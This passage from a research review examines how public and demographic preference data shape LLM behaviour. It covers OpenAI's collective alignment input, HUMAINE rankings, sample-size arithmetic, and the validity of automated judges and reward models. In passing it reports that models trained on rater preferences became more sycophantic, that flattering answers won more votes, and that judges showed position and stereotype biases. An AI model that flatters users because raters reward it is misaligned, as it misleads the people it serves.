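OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes. In one approach, a researcher read the responses and proposed new wording. In another, a model looked for patterns of disagreement, suggested changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to people's. Internal reviewers then decided which proposals to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update survey input from 1,000 global participants*, a news aggregator's account, reports that OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. The company rejected a proposal to allow political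 content tailored to particular people and deferred one on erotica.

A reasonable argument for this caution is that participants ranked the answers to each prompt in isolation and may not have considered the effects of mass political persuasion or the safety of children. But the arrangement gave the public only an advisory role, and OpenAI kept the final decision. It also did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

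*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) released more data from the same participants. For each prompt, people had rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The full dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. In a shorter version, most prompts have four criteria that were popular and compatible with one another.

The short list leaves out disagreement, much as the 75 clauses did. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes both a request to omit religious commentary unless the user asks for it and a request for relevant Islamic context, but the short list includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short list often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants.

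To test the criteria, the researchers had 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before, rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the answer that met the criteria better in a little over 60% of individual judgments. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings of the answers to a prompt, the criteria put about 75% of pairs in the same order as the average. Criteria like these can therefore predict a crowd's overall ranking much better than any one person's preferences, as one would expect when people disagree.

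The researchers also used the criteria to score five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. All scored above 50%, and they generally met about half the criteria on the short list. An internal version that complied more often with potentially harmful requests scored lowest. The researchers did not train a model on the criteria.

### From group agreement to everyday answers

Agreement is easier to reach in the Habermas Machine's task than in a chatbot's. The machine is given the opinion of every person who will judge its statement, whereas a chatbot usually answers people without being given their views. The machine's results therefore don't show that large models can already represent a population.

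Bakker and colleagues measured how much this matters. For some statements, they left out one or two members' opinions without telling the group. Those left out rated their agreement with the resulting statement about half a point lower, on a seven-point scale, than those whose opinions the model had read, but did not rate its quality significantly lower. Contributions from a few similar people therefore did not fully make up for being left out. The same problem arises when a model is trained on a panel's preferences, because nearly everyone who uses it was not on the panel.

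A group statement also has to be the same for everyone. As Tessler and colleagues point out, members may endorse a compromise because they consider the process fair, even if they would have written something different. Someone who asks a chatbot for a wedding toast or advice about a parent has no reason to accept a compromise with four strangers, because the chatbot can give each person a different answer.

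Collective Constitutional AI addresses the problem of representing a population more directly, because it targeted the US public and produced an ordinary chatbot. Its weakness is that participants voted on general principles without seeing how the model applied them. OpenAI's participants judged specific answers, but the prompts were chosen for being contentious, and the company used the judgments to revise its rules and assess existing models. Both projects lack a comparison in which a representative sample judges everyday answers from models trained with and without the public's input.

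## How the preferences of 23,000 human judges differ by age, ethnicity and politics

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, by Nora Petrova, Andrew Gordon and Enzo Blindow of the company Prolific, describes a project called HUMAINE. A broad sample of 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared everyday answers from 28 models. Prolific aimed to rank finished models, not to test a training method. The results still matter for every method that balances raters by demographics, because changing the mix of groups can change a model only if the groups prefer different answers.

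### How HUMAINE turns votes into rankings

Each judge picked a topic and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three turns, the judge said which model was better overall, or called a tie. The judge then did the same for four narrower qualities: task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation flowed, and trust, ethics and safety. An algorithm chose the pairs of models, favouring those whose result was hardest to predict.

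Prolific recruited judges from 22 strata, 12 British and 10 American, each defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. The strata overlap, so a 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat could take part in three of them.

To untangle the overlaps, Petrova and colleagues gave each model $i$ a global skill $\theta_i$ and a set of adjustments for the judge's age, ethnicity and politics. The advantage of model $i$ over model $j$ for a particular judge is

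$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(u_i - u_j), \qquad u_i = u_i^{\text{age}} + u_i^{\text{eth}} + u_i^{\text{pol}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ keeps the three adjustments together on about the same scale as one. The Bradley-Terry-Davidson model then converts the advantage into the chances of a win, a tie and a loss:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \qquad P(j \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}$$

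where $Z$ is the sum of the three numerators and $\nu$ sets how readily people call a tie. For two equally good models, $\nu = 0.22$ gives 10% ties and $\nu = 3.7$ gives 65%. With $\nu = 0$, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of $2\eta$.

The model is hierarchical, which means it also estimates how large the adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics usually are. If the age groups mostly agree, the model pulls an unusual estimate for one of them toward zero, because that estimate is probably a fluke.

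The last step is post-stratification, which weights each group's adjustment by the group's share of the census population. Suppose a model's adjustment is +0.2 among people under 35, zero in middle age and −0.2 among people over 55, and it faces an equally skilled opponent with no adjustments. Leaving ties aside, it wins 55.7% of comparisons among the young, 50% in middle age and 44.3% among the old. If the three groups make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population, its overall win rate is 49.4%. With groups of equal size it would be 50%, so the weighting makes little difference here, but it could reverse the order of two closely matched models.

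### Age matters more than ethnicity or politics

Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement by how far a model's rank in one group differs from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places when judges were grouped by age, 1.5 by politics and 1.3 by ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those over 55, and in the UK it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among the older judges in both countries and had a 95.6% chance of being the best model overall.

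Some of this movement must be sampling error, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart and chance differences don't cancel out in an average of absolute differences. The gap between 2.8 for age and 1.3 for ethnicity is therefore more informative than either number alone. As in PRISM, judges chose their own topics, which may explain part of the difference between old and young.

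The model adds up a separate adjustment for each attribute, so it gives being over 55 the same effect on Republicans and Democrats. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption using the share of ties. It held well for age and politics in the US, where combinations of the two explained only 7% of the variation between groups. For politics and ethnicity in the UK, combinations explained about 50%, though some groups were tiny (only 26 comparisons came from Black supporters of Reform UK). Quotas set on one attribute at a time also ignore these combinations.

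On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties, compared with 10% for the overall verdict. The simplest explanation is that these subjects seldom came up. Seven in ten conversations were requests for information, often about health, sport, technology or cooking, and two competent answers about cooking rarely differ in their ethics. A more representative sample of judges wouldn't help when the answers are nearly identical. People may also find safety hard to judge, or the models may have been equally safe.

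### Two-thirds predictable

By June 2026, 23,707 people had cast 50,769 votes with a clear winner in HUMAINE, which covered 51 models. Prolific's report on these results, *The State of HUMAINE*, says that software could predict a person's choice only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The predictor used measurable features of the two conversations, such as length, structure, hedging and flattery, along with quality scores from a language model. Prolific tried several ways to improve it. Having a language model read both conversations and pick a winner changed accuracy by about a point, even when the model also saw the judge's past reasoning. Sorting judges into hidden types with different tastes did not improve accuracy. Prolific also had a language model propose new features after seeing which answers people chose, but accuracy fell by 1.4 points when the model scored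 those features without knowing the winners.

Prolific suggests that 66% accuracy is a natural ceiling because a single underlying factor explains 65% of the variance in the five ratings each judge gave. The match is more likely a coincidence, because the two measures have different baselines. A predictor with no information is 50% accurate, while a factor with no explanatory power explains 0% of the variance.

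People's own inconsistency probably accounts for some of the missing 34%. Prolific has not yet asked the same people to repeat the same comparisons, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of this kind. Ten people returned after three days, and they preferred the same answer as before in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If a person picks their usual favourite with probability $p$ each time, two independent votes agree with probability

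$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which equals 0.68 when $p = 0.8$. Even a predictor that knew each person's leanings perfectly would then be right about only 80% of single votes. If some comparisons were much closer than others, the limit would be lower, down to 68%. The test was tiny and its answers differed in how they used stored information about the user, so the exact limit for HUMAINE could be quite different.

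Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a similar number in *PRISM-X*, which brought back 530 of PRISM's participants two years later to talk to four models side by side. Each participant both rated and ranked the models in one sitting, based on the same conversations, and the two methods gave the same favourite 68.8% of the time.

### What the 1% measures

In the detailed results of Prolific's report, age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in how engaged judges are, measured by how much they write in the optional comment boxes. The report's summary describes this as 1% of how people judge, but the figure does not directly measure whether, for example, older people prefer Gemini. The summary's list of traits also omits politics, one of HUMAINE's three main categories.

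Prolific sorted votes by how the four narrower ratings related to the overall verdict. In about 42% of votes, nearly all the ratings favoured the same model. In 41%, some favoured the winner and the rest were ties, and in 17% at least one favoured the loser. These patterns had little relation to the judges' demographics, with a Cramér's V of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation). No group was over- or under-represented in any pattern by much more than a percentage point.

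Judges seem to have individual styles. Someone who had judged in one style was 2.7 times as likely as chance to use it again on other models and topics. A person's history also helped to predict whether they would declare a tie, but barely helped to predict which model they would pick.

Prolific has a commercial interest in this research because it sells researchers access to its participants, a service it promotes on its website with articles such as *How the University of Bristol benchmarked LLM emotional intelligence with human data* (Banks, 2025). The original HUMAINE paper argues for demographically balanced samples and the later report argues for measuring people's psychology, and Prolific could supply participants for either. The weak result for demographics is somewhat more credible because it is awkward for a company that recruits by demographic group.

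### Why a weak predictor can reorder a leaderboard

Age moves a model by almost three places in the ranking, even though demographics do little to predict an individual's choices. Suppose that two age groups are the same size, and that 52% of the younger group and 48% of the older group prefer model A to model B. Knowing someone's age raises the chance of guessing their choice correctly only from 50% to 52%, and age explains 0.16% of the variation in choices (the square of the four-point gap). Yet with enough votes, A will reliably rank above B among the young and below it among the old.

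When 28 or 51 models are ranked and many are nearly tied, a difference of this size can move a model up several places. Prolific gives the same explanation for why DeepSeek's models ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Anthropic's Claude Opus models did the reverse. A shift of 2.8 places may therefore correspond to a very small change in how satisfied people are.

### Other evidence on demographics

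In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found much the same weakness in PRISM. Their model predicted ratings from features of the answers, with no information about who was rating, and put 65.8% of unseen pairs in the right order. Adding demographics and experience with chatbots lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points, presumably because the model learned patterns among its training participants that didn't hold for others. The most useful personal information, comments people had made in their other conversations, added only 0.13 points, while a better general-purpose predictor with no personal information added 1.11.

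Chen and colleagues still found stable differences between individuals in how much they valued longer answers. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later. But the typical participant had only six conversations, too few to measure one person's tastes. Longer answers scored clearly higher in the PRISM dataset but slightly lower in HUMAINE, perhaps because PRISM's models had been told to stay under 50 words, so a longer answer contained more information.

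In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) used 147,297 ratings to train and test an eight-billion-parameter model that predicted how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive each person would rate a text. They compared versions with and without the person's age, gender, race and education. Demographics improved predictions for people whose other ratings were in the training data, but an arbitrary ID number improved them far more. For new people, the gain from demographics was negligible. The model had mostly been using unusual combinations of traits to identify individuals, much as it used the ID numbers.

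Politics is an important exception. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared several kinds of information about a person on six datasets. Demographics added little on most of them, but on a survey of American political opinions, party affiliation was highly predictive. On the other tasks, a few of the person's past ratings worked better, as did a "value profile", a short description of the person's values that a language model had inferred from those ratings. (The results for PRISM were too noisy to settle the matter there.)

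Studies of harmful language, where people label texts instead of choosing between answers, found similar results. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between posts accounted for 92% of the variance in sexism labels, though ethnicity had a significant effect. In *Who and What?* (2026), how much raters valued care for others, as measured by a questionnaire, was the only trait that had an effect by itself in both halves of the data. Roughly 40% of the effects that replicated depended on the combination of a rater's trait and the words in the text. An average over many texts would hide a group's strong reaction to a few of them.

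Kirk and colleagues tested whether information about individual users improves a chatbot. They used PRISM to train two versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama chat model, one on everyone's pooled preferences and one that also learned a separate representation of each participant. Shown one answer from each of four models, returning participants chose the personalised version 31.8% of the time, the pooled version 28.5% and the original Llama 22.0%. They chose the fourth model, which received a description of the user in its prompt, 17.7% of the time, mainly because its answers were shorter. After longer conversations, the personalised and pooled versions no longer differed significantly in how often people ranked them first, so most of the benefit came from preferences that the participants shared.

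### What quotas can still do

These results show that demographics are a poor proxy for values. Suppose people under 35 make up half of a sample but 30% of the population, and age explains 1% of the variation in a choice that splits the public about evenly. The two age groups would differ by about 11 percentage points, and correcting the age balance would move the overall result by about two. Random sampling error matters more than this correction in a small panel, since the standard error with 145 randomly chosen people is about four points.

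Quotas also cannot correct a preference that most groups share. In HUMAINE, the more flattering answer won somewhat more often even after Prolific controlled for model quality. Kirk and colleagues trained two versions of Llama on PRISM, and both became more sycophantic. Participants gave sycophantic replies higher ratings, and a perfectly balanced panel would probably have done the same.

There is still a good case for keeping demographic quotas. Developers train one model on everyone's combined preferences, and small differences between groups can change the overall result when the alternatives are close. Quotas are also practical, because a recruiter can ask people their age before they start. Prolific acknowledges that its judging styles can't replace demographics in recruitment, because a person's style is known only after they have voted.

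Some demographic differences are also fairly large. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what PRISM's participants wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely to ask for warmth and support, and people with graduate degrees were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. The analysis was exploratory, and participants may not have mentioned things they took for granted. But a developer who sampled mostly male graduates would plausibly misjudge how friendly the public wants a chatbot to be.

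Quotas also let researchers notice when a model serves one group badly. It is sensible to keep them as a safeguard against a badly skewed sample, and to measure values directly when a study is about values. For political questions, that would mean a quota on party affiliation, which PRISM's census-matched samples and Sana and colleagues' panel both lacked.

### How many judges a comparison needs

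Small differences between groups take a great many votes to detect. The same is true of differences between models trained on different raters, such as the 52.0% and 61.8% win rates that Sana and colleagues obtained from an automated judge. By the usual standard, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the true win rate is $w$, the number of independent comparisons it needs is about

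$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{4\,(w - 0.5)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Because the distance from 50% is squared, halving that distance takes four times as many comparisons.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 61.8% | about 140 |
| 55.0% | about 780 |
| 53.1% | about 2,000 |
| 52.0% | about 4,900 |

One HUMAINE stratum, with about 2,000 comparisons, is enough to detect a win rate as low as 53.1%, but only if every comparison is between the same two models. Spread evenly over 28 models, the comparisons come to about 143 per model, enough to detect an average win rate of about 62%. This is why Petrova and colleagues analysed all the strata together instead of ranking the models separately in each. Ties leave even less usable data. At a 65% tie rate, 2,000 comparisons yield 700 clear verdicts on trust and safety, enough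 to detect a win rate of 55.3% for a single pair of models.

Showing that two groups disagree is harder than showing that one group has a preference, because both groups' estimates contain error. With 2,000 comparisons from each group, the smallest detectable gap is about 4.4 points. The 4-point gap between the younger people, who split 52/48, and the older people, who split 48/52, would be slightly too small to detect.

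All these figures assume that every comparison comes from a different person. Someone who dislikes long answers will tend to vote against the wordier model every time, so that person's fifth vote tells researchers less than a first vote from someone new. If each person votes $m$ times and the correlation between two votes by the same person is $\rho$, the required number of votes grows by a factor of

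$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If each person casts five votes and the correlation between votes by the same person is 0.2, the number of votes needed rises by a factor of 1.8, so detecting a 52.0% win rate takes about 8,800 votes instead of 4,900. If each person always gave the same verdict, it would take 24,500 votes from 4,900 people, because each person's repeat votes would add no information.

In HUMAINE, 9,681 people had made two or more comparisons by June 2026, and 2,386 had made at least five. Those who returned for a new round saw new pairs of models, which should keep the correlation between each person's judgments fairly low. It would probably be higher in an experiment with only two models, where each person judges the same pair repeatedly. Asking each person only once avoids the problem but requires more people.

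HUMAINE paid judges £9 an hour, and a typical comparison took 15 minutes, so each cost about £2.25. Testing a 52.0% win rate with 4,900 people would cost about £11,000 before recruitment fees, and testing a 61.8% win rate would cost a little over £300.

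## Whether automated judges can stand in for a population

Paying 4,900 people to compare two models is expensive, and a developer who changes the model has to pay again. Most studies of representative training therefore use an automated judge, which needs no recruitment. Researchers can also reuse it with the same instructions a year later to test a new model. The judge is useful only if it tracks the preferences of the target population, but researchers often check it for something else.

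### Agreement with itself, with the average person and with each group

The easiest check is whether a judge gives the same verdict twice, since it requires no people. GPT-5.2 did well on this check in Sana and colleagues' sortition study, so it wasn't picking at random. But a judge that always chose the longest answer would score 100%, even if people preferred other answers.

Comparing the judge with human ratings is better, but an average over all raters can hide differences between groups. Suppose two groups of equal size rate two models' answers from 1 to 5:

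| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Model Q | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The judge matches the average exactly for both models, but its score for P is 1.5 points away from each group's. It ranks P first, although group 2 prefers Q. Its scores also match the average only for this mix of people. If group 2 makes up 70% of the target population, the true averages are 2.4 for P and 2.5 for Q, so the judge ranks the wrong model first.

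Small groups are especially easy to miss. If a judge agrees with 85% of all votes and a group casts 10% of them, the judge could disagree with all of that group's votes and agree with 94% of the rest.

### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, collected human data that allows a more demanding check of automated judges. Overton pluralism is how well answers cover the range of views people hold. To measure it, they asked people who held a view whether an answer covered it, rather than having a language model decide.

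OvertonBench has 60 questions. Fifteen are political, on subjects such as tariffs and gun control, and 45 come from PRISM's conversations about values, such as "Should family always stick together?" Researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States through Prolific, with a mix of age, gender, ethnicity and political party that resembled the population's. Each participant took three questions. For each one, they wrote down their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. The models included GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and none is newer than the first half of 2025.

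An algorithm then grouped participants who had voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint. A model covers a viewpoint if the group gives its answer an average rating of at least 4, "mostly represented". For a question with $K$ viewpoints,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\{\bar{R}_c \geq 4\}$$

where $\bar{R}_c$ is the average rating from group $c$, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of people who hold it. On gun control, for instance, there were six viewpoints, and o4-mini covered two of them: that laws should be stricter, which 61% of participants held, and a mixed position, which 5% held. Its coverage was 0.33, or 0.66 with weights. The other seven models covered none.

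| | Viewpoints count equally | Weighted by number of holders |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Best model (DeepSeek V3) | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Covering only the most common viewpoint | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Covered by at least one of the eight models | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Seven of the eight models did worse on the weighted measure than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only people with the most common view. One reason may be that people who share a view still disagree about whether an answer represents it, so an average of 4 is hard to reach in a large group.

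The weighted score is the better guide to a population because very few people held many of the viewpoints. About 60 participants answered each question, and on the political questions they formed 9.6 groups on average. The question on gay conversion therapy produced 13 groups, and the published scores imply that 11 of them had only one member. The unweighted score gives each of these people as much influence as a group of dozens.

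The ranking of the models also depended on the subject. o4-mini came first on the political questions and DeepSeek V3 last, but on the PRISM questions DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini was near the bottom.

### How well a judge reproduced the ratings

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict people's ratings on the 15 political questions. For each prediction, it received the participant's written view and that person's ratings of the other seven answers to the same question. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Using the average of the person's seven other ratings as the prediction gave an error of 0.70, so Gemini did only slightly better than an average of ratings the person had already given.

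Demographics were a poor substitute for a person's other ratings. In a pilot test on 250 ratings, four judge models given only a person's age, sex, ethnicity and politics predicted the exact rating 22% to 28% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 22% of the time when given demographics and 59% when given the person's seven other ratings.

The researchers report that the automated benchmark reproduced the human ranking of models with a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means the same order. To get this figure, they replaced one model's human ratings with the judge's predictions, kept the human ratings for the other seven, and compared the new ranking with the original. They did this for each model in turn and averaged the results. The test is much easier than it sounds. The rank correlation is

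$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Moving one model by $k$ places shifts $k$ others by one place each, so $\sum d^2 = k^2 + k$. If the judge put each replaced model in a random position among the eight, this sum would average 13.1, and the correlation would still be about 0.84.

The judge's ranking of all eight models has a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ranking, mainly because the judge ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and people ranked it seventh. Without that model, the correlation is 0.68. The human ranking is uncertain, since only two of the eight models differed significantly from the average on these questions, so even a good judge might not have reproduced it. But the 0.88 figure is not evidence that this judge reproduced the ranking. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest using the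 judge to shortlist models and people to make the final comparison, which is sensible if the shortlist is long.

More encouragingly, the judge's errors were about the same size for men and women and across ethnic groups, and differed only slightly by party. But the judge had seven ratings from every person, which judges in most training studies don't have.

Researchers have also begun to train models for Overton pluralism with automated measures. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) reports on models of 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters trained to present several perspectives on a question. On one automated test, the larger model scored 37.4% higher, in relative terms, than a 20-billion-parameter model. During training, a program set the reward by comparing the model's perspectives with a reference list that a language model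 had generated and people had reviewed. GPT-5.4 also served as a judge. These methods can detect whether an answer mentions a view, but the people who hold that view may still feel misrepresented.

### Telling a judge whose view to take

Researchers who lack earlier ratings often tell the judge to answer as a member of a group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* tests this with 43,402 ratings by 971 people, who judged the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of work emails. The judges were 23 open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, including the base and chat versions of 11 models. The fit between a judge and a group is one minus the normalised Wasserstein distance between their ratings, so 1 is a perfect match.

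One comment about abortion laws shows why the whole spread of ratings matters. The four men and four women who rated it gave the same average rating. But the men used only two ratings, the middle of the scale and one in the lower half, while two women found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle and one found it very offensive. A judge that matched only the average would miss this difference. When told to answer as a woman, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave an 84% probability to "not offensive at all" and almost none to the top of the scale.

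When the prompt included no profile, all the base models and most of the chat models matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters, and every model came closest to college-educated raters. The models matched men and women about equally well. Among chat models, the average gap between White and Black raters was 0.047, the same as moving about a fifth of the ratings by one step on the five-point scale. Groups with fewer raters have noisier ratings, which can exaggerate such gaps, but the order of the groups stayed the same for the chat models after a correction for this.

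Adding a profile improved base models' fit with every racial, gender and educational group. For chat models, which researchers normally use as judges, the average effect was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The fit improved for White raters, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree, but worsened for Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees. The largest loss was for Black raters, at 0.033 over the three tasks and 0.074 on offensiveness. For Black women, the loss on offensiveness was 0.087.

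Comparing how far each group's offensiveness ratings really differed from the average with how far the profile moved the chat models helps to explain this. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Profile | Real difference from the average rater | Change in the judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |

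The automated judges exaggerated a real difference for Black raters and produced a difference for women where almost none existed. This looks more like a stereotype about who takes offence than knowledge of how these raters responded.

Among the chat models, larger judges tended to fit people in general better (a correlation of 0.85). But across all 23 models, size had almost no correlation (0.016) with how much a profile helped. Larger models apparently get better at judging the text, but not at judging how one group's reaction differs from another's.

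More detailed profiles may not help either. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of the demographic attributes in five datasets, on five models with 3 billion to 12 billion parameters. They measured agreement with people mostly by weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect. The best results usually came from one to three attributes, and the full profile was never the best. On toxicity, at least one profile improved agreement for four of the five models. Mistral's rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt included LGBTQ status and political affiliation. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile, and adding race lowered Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

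Some of the gains may be due to chance. The toxicity dataset has eight attributes, which make 255 possible profiles, and the best of these could beat no profile by luck. The full profile is only one of the 255, so it was unlikely to rank first. However, it did significantly worse than no profile for most models on that task, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues report their results by attribute, not by group. Adding race raised Qwen's agreement on offensiveness from 0.205 to 0.256, but this is an average over all raters. White raters predominate in several of the datasets, so the average could rise even if agreement with Black raters fell. The researchers also found that the attributes that best predicted people's ratings did not reliably help the judge, so a developer can't choose a profile based only on how much the groups differ. The study did not test larger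 models.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

A reward model is also an automated judge, and its preferences shape the language model directly during training. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models questions from Pew surveys with each possible answer, and converted the scores $r(q,c)$ for question $q$ and answer $c$ into shares:

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

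Yang then compared these shares with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The reward models differed a lot in how well they matched people overall, but they tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. This is nearly the opposite of the college-educated default in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, so findings about one type of judge and task may not carry over to another.

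The scale of the scores may explain part of the difference. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten would leave their order unchanged but make the resulting shares far more uneven. A model whose scores are close together produces nearly equal shares, which tend to fit the most divided groups. The consistent ranking of groups could therefore partly reflect how divided each group is, rather than whose opinions the models favour.

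Yang also tried three ways of specifying a group in the prompt. None reliably improved the match with that group, and most of the models did better without them. Yang collected most of the data in 2024, so newer reward models may respond differently.

### Two-thirds agreement and 98.8% agreement

Recent tests of automated judges against people have produced very different results. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where people submit their own data and choose between two AI-written analyses. Three language models judged 500 of these comparisons and agreed with the user's vote 66% to 67% of the time, about as often as Prolific's software could predict people's choices in HUMAINE.

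Inconsistent voting by users can't explain all of the disagreement. It would pull their choices toward 50/50, but users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for the judges. The judges more often favoured analyses that had run more tools and produced more files. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users picked the more correct report 40.5% of the time, and the judges picked it 68% to 78% of the time. The judges had decided which report was more correct, so this doesn't prove that the users chose badly. The judges also ranked the 12 models differently from the users, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.64 between each judge's ranking and the users'.

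Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, found almost perfect agreement between automated and human judges on a narrower task. They gave models scenarios in which two equally qualified candidates, for example for a job or a flat, differed only in demographics. Claude Opus 4.8 then labelled each answer as favouring the first candidate, the second or neither. A human annotator who could not see these labels gave the same one for 98.8% of 720 answers, and a judge model from OpenAI agreed with Claude on 99.2%.

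The answer to the labelling question is in the text. If a model recommends interviewing the second candidate, any careful reader will label the response the same way. On DSArena, the right answer is whatever the user preferred, so a judge that doesn't know the user can only guess, and another person would often guess wrong too. The 98.8% therefore shows that the judge reads accurately, not that it shares anyone's preferences.

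Many of the judgments in studies of representative training fall between these two cases. In Ali and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-4o-mini scored emotional awareness, which is a named quality but one that groups may understand differently.

The level of agreement limits how far a judge's win rate can be from people's. A judge and a voter can make the two win rates differ only when they choose different answers, so if they agree on a share $a$ of comparisons,

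$$\big|w_{\text{judge}} - w_{\text{people}}\big| \leq 1 - a$$

where $w$ is a model's win rate on the same comparisons. With 98.8% agreement, the two are within 1.2 points. With two-thirds agreement, they could be 33 points apart. If GPT-5.2 agreed with Americans at that rate, the Hard Panel's 61.8% win rate would be compatible with anything from 28% to 95% among people. The extremes are unlikely, because they require every error to favour the same model, but a consistent taste for one style could produce a fairly large gap.

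### What a study has to report

A study that uses an automated judge's win rate as evidence about a population should also report the win rate among people from each relevant group on the same comparisons. Percentage agreement with individual votes is less useful for preferences, because people are inconsistent, which keeps agreement low even for a good judge. Averaging over many people removes most of that noise and leaves the systematic differences between the judge and each group, which could mislead a developer.

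The validation has to use the same kind of question as the main test, because a judge that labels toxicity well may still predict poorly which wedding toast older people would prefer. Wu and Bodhwani add that human checks matter most for perspectives unfamiliar to the judge, which are often the ones that representative training is meant to include. The validation also needs answers from the models being compared, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's largest error on OvertonBench was for a single model.

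If the prompt gives the judge a demographic profile, the study should report the judge's fit for each group with and without the profile. The study should also present the answers in both orders. Bhargava and colleagues found that all six models they tested favoured the first candidate when they had to choose between two identical ones, so position may decide the result when two answers are about equally good.

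*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides data for such a check on political questions. In the study, 7,434 people in the United States each stated their positions on four of 20 divisive issues and rated one AI answer per issue. On average, the liberal side approved of the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama more than the conservative side did. When answers gave each side a paragraph, the two sides approved almost equally, with an average difference below 5%. An automated judge of political answers should be able to reproduce both results. The second result also suggests that one judge could sometimes represent two opposing groups, because people who disagree about an issue may still approve of the same answer. Each of the 1,600 answers has only about 19 ratings, so the comparison would have to pool many answers.

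This kind of validation is affordable. Paying the 385 people needed to estimate one group's win rate to within five points would cost about £870 at HUMAINE's rates, before recruitment fees.
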